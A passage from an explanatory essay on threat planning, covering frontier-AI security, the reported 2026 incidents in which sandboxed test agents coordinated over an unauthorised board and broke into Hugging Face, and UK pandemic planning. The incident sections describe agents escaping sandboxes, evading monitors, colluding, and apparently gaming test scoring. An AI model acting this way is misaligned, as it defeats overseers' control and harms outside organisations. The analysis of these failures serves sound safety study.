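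Insiders fit less well into this ranking, because an engineer who runs the servers already has access that a foreign agency may spend months trying to get. Although insiders are placed in the third category, a site at SL4 has dealt with them only if the attackers considered at that level include recruited employees with as much access as the insider in question.

Anthropic addresses insiders separately in its most serious cases. When AI can fully automate the work of large research teams, the company recommends security of roughly SL4 for the whole industry. It also recommends measures that stop malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, from using the model to cause a catastrophe. These include strict internal rules, monitoring, and dividing access so that nobody has all of it. American nuclear regulators also list the internal threat separately. Because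 a model working inside the company is also an insider, Anthropic plans to watch for worrying behaviour by AI systems as well as by people.

The attacker's goal also matters. RAND designed its security levels to protect against theft, but Anthropic also worries about people who secretly modify a model. Keeping a model secret, like encrypting a message, does not guarantee protection against tampering. A limit on how much data can leave the building makes theft harder but does not stop someone inside from altering the model.

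Anthropic's recommendation for models this capable is otherwise designed to cover the lesser threats. It repeats the protections against weapon makers and misaligned models at a higher standard and adds measures against insiders. A developer that followed it in full would therefore meet most of the requirements at the lower thresholds. This works because Anthropic included the lesser requirements in the recommendation instead of assuming that guarding against the largest threat would meet them.

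The company says that it cannot commit to this standard, or to the other recommendations for the whole industry, without regard to what competitors do. It also suggests that developers plan for the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by an industry-wide safety regime. If two rivals accepted such a regime, neither would have to treat the other as a threat to its weights. An agreement can thus reduce the largest threat a developer has to plan for, but the developer is then protected from its rival only while the agreement lasts.

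In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model until January to strengthen its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computers for its most sensitive models, much as the Defense Science Board wanted the highest protection for a small part of the American force. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These fixes support the coverage argument, because neither a state nor a petty thief can use a flaw that has been fixed.

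### Attacking one's own model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so no one needs to steal them. The developer of such an *open-weight* model can't limit who uses it, monitor what they do or recall it. Before release, though, the developer can find out how dangerous the worst users could make the model.

In August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI *fine-tuned* (further trained) the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model with secret weights that the company had placed below its High threshold in both subjects. In biology, the fine-tuned model was perhaps slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

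This test is the strongest use of the coverage argument in AI safety, because it comes close to a proof:

1. Suppose the testers can do everything to the model that a weaker attacker can do.
2. The most dangerous version that the weaker attacker can make is then among the versions that the testers can make.
3. If the most dangerous version the testers can make is still below the threshold, so is the weaker attacker's.

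OpenAI therefore did not have to study each criminal or hobbyist who might download the model. Most of them have far less computing power and experience in training models than OpenAI.

Step 3 is about the most dangerous version that the testers can make, but they may not have made it. Training involves many choices, and the testers may have missed a better one, as the search for harmful changes to a picture sometimes did. Step 1 can also become false after the release, because the published weights will still be available if someone develops better training methods or collects better data a year later. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies had almost nothing in their frameworks about tracking such outside changes.

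The result also applies only to the tasks in the test. OpenAI's experiment covered biology and cybersecurity, so it did not show whether someone could make the model unusually good at fraud. A model that fails a hard task can still succeed at an easier one, so even the biology results do not rule out that the model could help with less demanding crimes.

Comparisons with other available models raise a problem with premise 3. Suppose each developer may publish a model that is 5 per cent more capable than the best one already available. Each release makes little difference, but fifteen successive releases double the capability that anyone can download. Stelling and colleagues report a similar worry about frameworks that measure risk against competitors. If one company lowers its standards, the others have a lower standard to compare themselves with.

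### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

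The incident killed nobody and caused far less damage than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. It was a smaller threat in the coverage argument's sense, and the defences did not cover it.

The main defence was a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to isolate a test from the outside world. Safeguards against misuse can do little in such a test, because the developer itself has asked the model to attack something. The sandbox failed, and monitoring did not catch the attack in time. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

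OpenAI had warned in general terms, in its 2025 framework, that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to deal with all other risks. A general safeguard such as a sandbox covers many threats, so its failure exposes the company to many at once. As at Three Mile Island, the problem occurred even though someone had described it beforehand.

Developers have no established defence against the largest threat of this kind, a model that escapes control for good. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 6 per cent for measures against loss of control, the lowest for any kind of safeguard. The break-in is therefore little evidence about whether premise 2 is true, because there was no good defence against the largest threat that could have failed to stop a smaller one. It does show that a company cannot rely on the premise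 before it has built the defence.

The evidence against premise 3 is stronger. A sandbox that can hold one agent may not hold hundreds that share what they learn, and a monitor that reads each agent's work separately may miss what the agents are doing together.

METR also thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Someone watching for a model that seeks power or tries to escape may overlook one that is only trying too hard to do well.

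Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly, some as early as April. The tests should have kept the models away from real targets. According to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from this claim.

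The disagreement affects which defences would work. If a model attacks a real company because it has developed harmful aims, a test that reveals those aims could prevent the attack. But a model that mistakes the company for part of an exercise may pass every test of its intentions and still do the damage. A defence against the more frightening, scheming model would then miss an obedient model given the wrong target. Properly separating tests from the outside world protects against both.

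In both cases, the harm occurred before the developer had decided whether to release anything. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI researchers for concentrating on that decision in *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The paper points out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of choices they made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in a test. The incidents support this criticism, since anyone who had asked only whether the finished model was safe for the public would have missed the danger to Hugging Face.

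After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on its most advanced models because of their growing ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). It also began to rewrite its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power required.

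In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further safeguards after release. The company had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

Layers of defense help most when they fail for different reasons. If a sandbox and a monitor each miss one attack in 100, and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If the same skill defeats both, close to one in 100 may get through. The British grid had this problem when a single lightning strike took out several generators.

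### Why developers put the worst harms first

The best reason for starting with catastrophes is that nobody may get a chance to learn from one. Developers can study smaller harms, such as a wave of fraud, and improve their safeguards. OpenAI, for example, changed its defences within weeks of the 2026 break-in. But the lessons of a pandemic that kills millions come too late. A company that can correct its small mistakes may therefore sensibly concentrate on anticipating the large ones.

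Developers also worry that a longer list of threats would distract them. OpenAI says it set a high bar for including a risk so that the most severe ones would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused for a similar reason. Each additional threat needs its own tests and specialists, and a company that gave rude answers as much attention as biological weapons would probably guard poorly against the weapons.

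Lesser harms also have other defences. Banks look for fraud, the police investigate it, and developers forbid it in their rules for users. Far fewer people are in a position to stop a new kind of pathogen.

These are good arguments for putting the worst harms first, but like Troxell's defence of the two-war force, they do not show that guarding against the largest threat also covers the smaller ones. They depend on something else dealing with the smaller threats. The safety frameworks leave those threats to other policies and do not establish whether those policies deal with them.

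### What 272 experts thought

Developers chose the threats in their frameworks by judgement, which can be compared with the judgement of a larger group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then change their answers.

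The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They made one estimate assuming that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and another assuming that they would take practical, affordable ones. The table gives average estimates for four of the five risks the experts rated most severe.

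| Risk | No new measures (%) | Practical measures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 12 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0 | 11 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 | 7 |

The first two rows support the developers' choice of threats. But the experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10 per cent or more if nobody took new measures, so no single threat was far above the rest. Even with practical measures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. OpenAI doesn't track the last three of these, which come more from the structure of the economy than from what one model can do.

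The percentages may be too high, and they are hard to compare. Specialists often give disasters higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do, and those who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, depending on how many knew the subject, so a difference between two risks may partly reflect who answered. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps make a biological weapon belongs in both of the first two rows.

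Saeri and colleagues argue that some safeguards could reduce many risks at once. A single model can help with cyberattacks, false information and weapons, so securing its weights or filtering its answers may protect against all three. They do not expect safeguards on models to solve problems such as the concentration of power, which they would leave to competition policy, labour protections and other public measures. This fits the difference between general and single-subject safeguards. However, it is the researchers' reasoning, not a finding, because they did not ask the experts which measures would work.

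The estimates for all 24 risks fell when the experts assumed practical measures, but they imagined measures against AI risks in general, so the drop isn't evidence that a defence against the worst risks covers the others. A survey could test for coverage by asking for a third set of estimates that assumes developers had taken strong measures against weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and had done nothing new about the rest.

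## Choosing a few threats that cover the rest

From 2005 until the Covid-19 pandemic, British governments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. By 2019, officials were planning for a flu pandemic that would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people. Their only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, but they expected it to work for other diseases too. The idea had a slogan, "ready for flu, ready for anything", which appears in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024.

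### One scenario for every pandemic

Officials grouped similar risks, as reactor engineers group accidents, instead of trying to describe every emergency. For each group they wrote a *reasonable worst case*, a plausible event bad enough to test the country's preparations. They had two for infectious diseases, an influenza pandemic and a new disease modelled on SARS, the coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002–2003. In the 2019 version of the second scenario, the new disease killed 200 people and made 2,000 ill.

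These scenarios called for different defences. Officials assumed that basic *contact tracing* (finding the people a patient may have infected) would control the small outbreak. They thought a new influenza virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain, so the strategy for it was mostly about coping with the sick and the dead. Covid-19 spread on the scale of influenza but required more tracing, quarantine and border screening than either scenario had included. A country fully prepared for both scenarios could still have traced contacts for only a couple of thousand cases.

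The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the missing scenario a fundamental error. It agreed that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, but faulted planners for treating it as representative of all pandemics. The Inquiry also rejected some witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had already shown that another coronavirus might spread more widely.

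Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that it was a worse mistake to plan for coping with a pandemic's deaths instead of preventing them. The strategy assumed 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Hancock had been responsible for it since 2018, so he had a reason to blame the thinking he inherited, but he has a point. Unless Britain was willing to accept that many deaths, its plan did not cover influenza either. A serious attempt to slow influenza might also have helped against Covid-19, so some of the trouble came from preparing badly for the largest threat rather than from preparing only for it.

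### What the government changed

The Inquiry recommended that the governments of the UK assess a wider range of scenarios, including combinations of risks. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit in charge of risk assessment from 2016 to 2020, had told the Inquiry that several pandemic scenarios would take too much work and that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity".

In its response, the UK government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one worst case alone. Its guidance now requires departments to write several different scenarios. If two versions of a risk need significantly different preparations, the government lists them separately in the national assessment. It kept a single worst case as the benchmark for general capabilities, which it could use in any emergency. This is reasonable for demands that grow with the size of the event. An influenza pandemic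 is a good guide to how many hospital beds the country might need, but Britain's influenza scenario gave no idea of how many contact tracers.

The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the influenza strategy in March 2026 and is organised around five routes of infection: air, mouth, blood or sex, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. The health department is writing a response plan for each route, beginning with respiratory diseases. According to the government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) will also build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, which both of the old scenarios left out.

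Sorting diseases by route of transmission is a sensible start, because masks don't protect against diseases spread by mosquitoes. But influenza and Covid-19 are both respiratory. A planner who chose influenza to represent all respiratory diseases would repeat the mistake of preparing for influenza but not Covid-19, so each route needs several scenarios.

The UKHSA's first Health Security Risk Assessment, published in June 2026, covers a wider range of threats, with seven categories of hazard according to Xinhua's *Pandemic respiratory infections remain greatest threat to UK health security* (2026). In one scenario, a new influenza makes more than half the population ill. In another, warm summers let the Asian tiger mosquito settle in London and the southern ports, and people catch dengue in Britain for the first time. *UKHSA assessment features E. coli and Salmonella examples* (Whitworth,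 2026) adds that the assessment includes outbreaks of food poisoning. Dengue would do far less harm than the influenza, but preparing hospitals for influenza would not control mosquitoes.

Nobody yet knows how well the new approach works. The UK government tested its readiness in a national exercise in autumn 2025 and expects to publish the full findings in winter 2026. It says the strategy is about building capabilities and does not set out how the government would respond to an actual pandemic.

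### A procedure

Hammond was right that nobody can plan for everything. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, also told the Inquiry that a specific response for every eventuality was impossible, and he favoured general capabilities instead. Usher Institute's *Sustained investment in pandemic preparedness essential for global health security* (2026) reports a similar view from a medical journal, that flexible systems matter more than guessing the next pathogen. But somebody still has to decide which capabilities to build and how large to make them. A planner can do this without studying every threat in detail:

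1. List the threats and roughly rate what each one demands of the defence.
2. Cross out every threat that another one dominates, meaning that the other demands at least as much in every respect.
3. From the threats that are left, choose the smallest set that includes the highest rating for each demand. Analyse these threats in detail and build the defence to meet them.
4. Test the defence on a sample of the other threats, singly and in combination.
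5. Revise the list after incidents.

If the ratings are right and the list of demands is complete, a defence that meets the highest rating for each demand covers every threat on the list. The planner only has to analyse one threat with the highest rating for each demand, so a list of 500 threats with six demands needs at most six detailed analyses.

Step 1 is about demands, so a score for likelihood and harm cannot replace it. Britain's public list of national risks gained several cyber risks in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems all received the same scores, a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a moderate impact. A planner who looked only at the scores might study one and skip the other two. But a water company has to keep its pumps and treatment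 works running, while the police have to protect evidence and their staff.

### The museum with five threats

The imaginary museum faced an armed raid, a night burglary and theft by an employee. Suppose its director adds a fire and a cyberattack on the alarms to the list, which bring two new demands. All the ratings are made up.

| Threat | Force | Inside access | Network security | Fire protection |
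|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed raid | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Night burglary | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft by an employee | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Cyberattack | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The raid dominates the burglary, but no other threat on the list dominates another. Each of the remaining four has the highest rating in one column, so the museum has to analyse all four and build a defence rated (9, 9, 8, 7). The procedure saves the museum only one analysis out of five, which hardly seems worth the effort.

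The saving is larger on a longer list. Suppose the director adds forty lesser threats, such as pickpockets, vandals, a fire in a waste bin and a fraudulent email to the ticket office. If none of them has a higher rating than the four or adds a new demand, the museum still has to analyse only four threats out of 45. One of the forty is a burglary in which an employee leaves a door unlocked, with ratings of (5, 6, 0, 0). No single threat dominates it, because the raid requires too little defence against insiders and the employee threat requires none against force. The burglary therefore stays on the list after step 2, but step 3 removes it because a defence built for both the raid and the employee threat covers it.

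Guarding against a set of threats also makes the result less sensitive to errors in the ratings. The raid's rating for inside access is only one point higher than the burglary's, so a small mistake could mean that the raid does not dominate the burglary. The museum would still be safe, because it is building nine points of protection against insiders to stop the employee.

For step 4, the director hires someone to play the burglar. The museum's doors can hold off raiders for ten minutes, long enough for the police to arrive. But nobody notices the burglar, so he has all night to work on the door, and he gets inside by four in the morning. The list had again left out the ability to notice an intruder. Once the director adds that column, the burglary has the highest rating in it. The museum then has to analyse five of the 45 threats.

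The museum also needs to test its defences together. Its exits unlock when the fire alarm sounds, as they should, so a thief can set off the alarm and walk out with a painting. Ratings in separate columns do not show this conflict because the defences against fire and theft each work alone.

If a plan fails to cover one in ten of the threats on a long list, ten tests chosen at random have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It takes 22 tests to raise the chance to 90 per cent. Since attackers do not choose at random, some of the tests should use the threats that least resemble those the planner has analysed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to find such threats for AI systems. Assessors go through what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society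 it could affect, and sample hazards from each. The method is meant to replace testing only for the dangers that people mention most often.

Step 5 applies to other people's incidents as well as one's own. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* reports that Britain added a large failure of digital systems to its list in 2026, drawing on the worldwide computer outage that began with the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. Britain also removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies because it had come to rely on them less. But planners can learn the wrong lesson from an incident. After SARS, Britain revised its scenarios but took the size of that outbreak as a guide to the size of the next one.

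### Sorting new threats as they appear

The procedure works best for planners who can start with a list. Security officials, however, often have a defence already and keep hearing of new ways to get past it. In *Emerging Threats and Security Planning*, a RAND paper on terrorism, Jackson and Frelinger (2009) suggest that they first ask whether the new threat is a *niche threat*, one that existing security efforts can deal with, and if not, how easily attackers could carry it out. Planners should give most attention to the threats that attackers are most likely to carry out successfully.

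Suppose the museum hears of three new crimes. Thieves might lower a drone through the skylight, dig a tunnel from the cellar next door, or send an email that appears to come from a lender and asks the museum to ship a painting to a false address. The skylight already has an alarm and guards who respond to it, so the drone is a niche threat. Nothing in the museum's defence would stop the tunnel or the email. Sending the email is far easier than digging the tunnel, so the museum should deal with the email first.

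The question about niche threats is better than the usual coverage argument because it compares the new threat with the existing security, not with a larger threat that planners once studied. It also allows for threats that look small but expose a new weakness. Ranking the remaining threats by how easy they are to carry out makes sense when attackers switch methods, since they are likely to use whatever has become easiest. Planners have to update the ranking whenever the defence changes, as when the bank's new vault door made cash vans the better target.

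Ranking threats by how easy they are to carry out is less useful for accidents, since nobody carries them out on purpose. It can also put a catastrophe that is hard to cause below a fraud that is easy to commit. Jackson and Frelinger do consider consequences when they decide which threats existing security can absorb, but a planner who then ranks the rest by ease alone may leave the worst one until last. Their method is good for keeping a list of threats up to date without chasing every new idea at once, but poor for making the first list.

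### Planning for two scenarios

Many organisations have no list of threats because making one seems too much work. The software developer Jacob Kaplan-Moss, in *Two Scenario Threat Modeling* (2025), offers them a method that takes less than a day. They write two detailed stories, one about a worst case, such as losing all their customers' data, and one about something fairly likely that would still hurt. In his example of a likely scenario, a company puts a test version of its website online by mistake. An attacker makes it crash, finds a password in the error message and uses it to copy a backup with the names and addresses of 30 per cent of the users.

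For the museum, the two threats to choose would probably be the raid and the theft by an employee. A defence built for both would also cover the burglary, at least according to the original list of demands, but not the cyberattack or the fire. Planning for both is still much better than planning for the raid alone.

Kaplan-Moss claims that two well-chosen scenarios can yield nearly as much useful insight as a much longer exercise. He says he knows of no formal study and is relying on experience. He compares his method to research on software testing, in which one user reveals almost a third of what there is to learn about a design and each further user adds less. If each scenario likewise revealed a third of the problems independently, two would reveal only 56 per cent and five would reveal 87 per cent. Two may do better if the planner chooses scenarios that have little in common.

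Choosing a likely scenario matters as much as having a second one. Britain also had two scenarios for infectious diseases, and both were meant as worst cases. Lord Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the Covid Inquiry that the government was slow to act in early 2020 because it concentrated on how likely the worst case was and not enough on what would probably happen (Civil Service World, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

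### Working back from the loss

Both methods begin with threats that somebody has thought of. *Systems-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, begins with the losses that an organisation wants to prevent. Engineers use it in aviation, railways and the car industry. It has four stages:

1. List the unacceptable losses and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
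3. For each command, ask whether it could cause a hazard if someone fails to give it, gives it when it is wrong, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or keeps it going too long. These are *unsafe control actions*.
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about.

At Three Mile Island, the crew could command the emergency pumps to cut back. Stage 3 would have led an analyst to ask what happens if they do so while the reactor is losing water, whatever the size of the leak. That command is easy to pick out in hindsight, and the analysis would also have listed many other unsafe commands. But the method does cover people's actions, which the calculations for large pipe breaks left out.

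An analyst can go through every loss or begin with the gravest. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) suggests using STPA for the most capable AI models, whose developers describe workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of finding hazards. He demonstrates it on an AI agent that does research inside a company unsure whether it can trust the agent. He lists six losses and 18 hazards, then follows one loss and one hazard through the remaining stages. Within that narrower analysis, he selects four unsafe control actions to show a variety of causes, not because they matter most.

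Preventing the hazard Mylius chose could help protect the company from four of the six losses, but the other 17 hazards would still need attention. An analyst who stopped after the most serious loss would again be assuming that guarding against the largest threat covers the smaller ones, although the list would show what the analyst had left out. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and he recommends using it to check developers' existing tests and thresholds, not to replace them.

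Even a complete STPA covers only the system in the diagram. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use the method to produce prompts that help operators find ways people could lose control of an AI system. They limited their work to a simple arrangement with one controller, and they acknowledge that it does not fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves or systems in which nobody has overall control. Their prompts were not designed for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together.

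### When a full list is worth the cost

These methods take very different amounts of work. Kaplan-Moss's exercise takes less than a day. Mylius describes a trial of STPA at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Finding the same defects before the system was built would probably have led Google to prevent at least four major incidents. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is 223 pages long and is only the public version of a classified assessment.

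Rating a threat takes much less time than analysing it. If a rating takes an hour and a full analysis takes 100, the museum can rate its 45 threats and analyse five of them in 545 hours, compared with 4,500 hours for analysing them all. Suppose this costs 20,000 more than studying the raid alone and has a one in ten chance of revealing a gap as serious as the one the employee exploits, whose thefts cost 400,000 a year on average. If closing the gap costs little, the museum saves an average of 40,000 in the first year, twice the extra cost.

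The same reasoning weakens Hammond's objection to more pandemic scenarios. Officials later estimated that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25 per cent fall in Britain's GDP between February and April 2020. Nobody can say how much of this a better plan would have prevented, but even a small chance of a milder crisis would have justified hiring a few more planners. Her unit may well have lacked the staff to prepare more scenarios, but that doesn't show that influenza could represent every pandemic.

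A full list is most valuable when the harm would be irreversible, when attackers can look for gaps, or when the defence will last for decades and be expensive to change. It is also more valuable if many people can use it. Local emergency planners, companies and charities all draw on Britain's national list, so they don't each have to make their own. Mylius expects language models to do more of this analysis, which would lower the cost, although they may tend to suggest dangers that people already list.

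One scenario is enough when the threats differ only in size and the defence works at least as well against the small ones, as with a river wall. It is also enough when the attackers share a goal and the planner can prove that the strongest can do everything the others can. A small organisation may reasonably stop at two scenarios if it can recover from whatever it has missed. For example, a shop that loses a day's takings to an unforeseen trick can recover and add the trick to its list.
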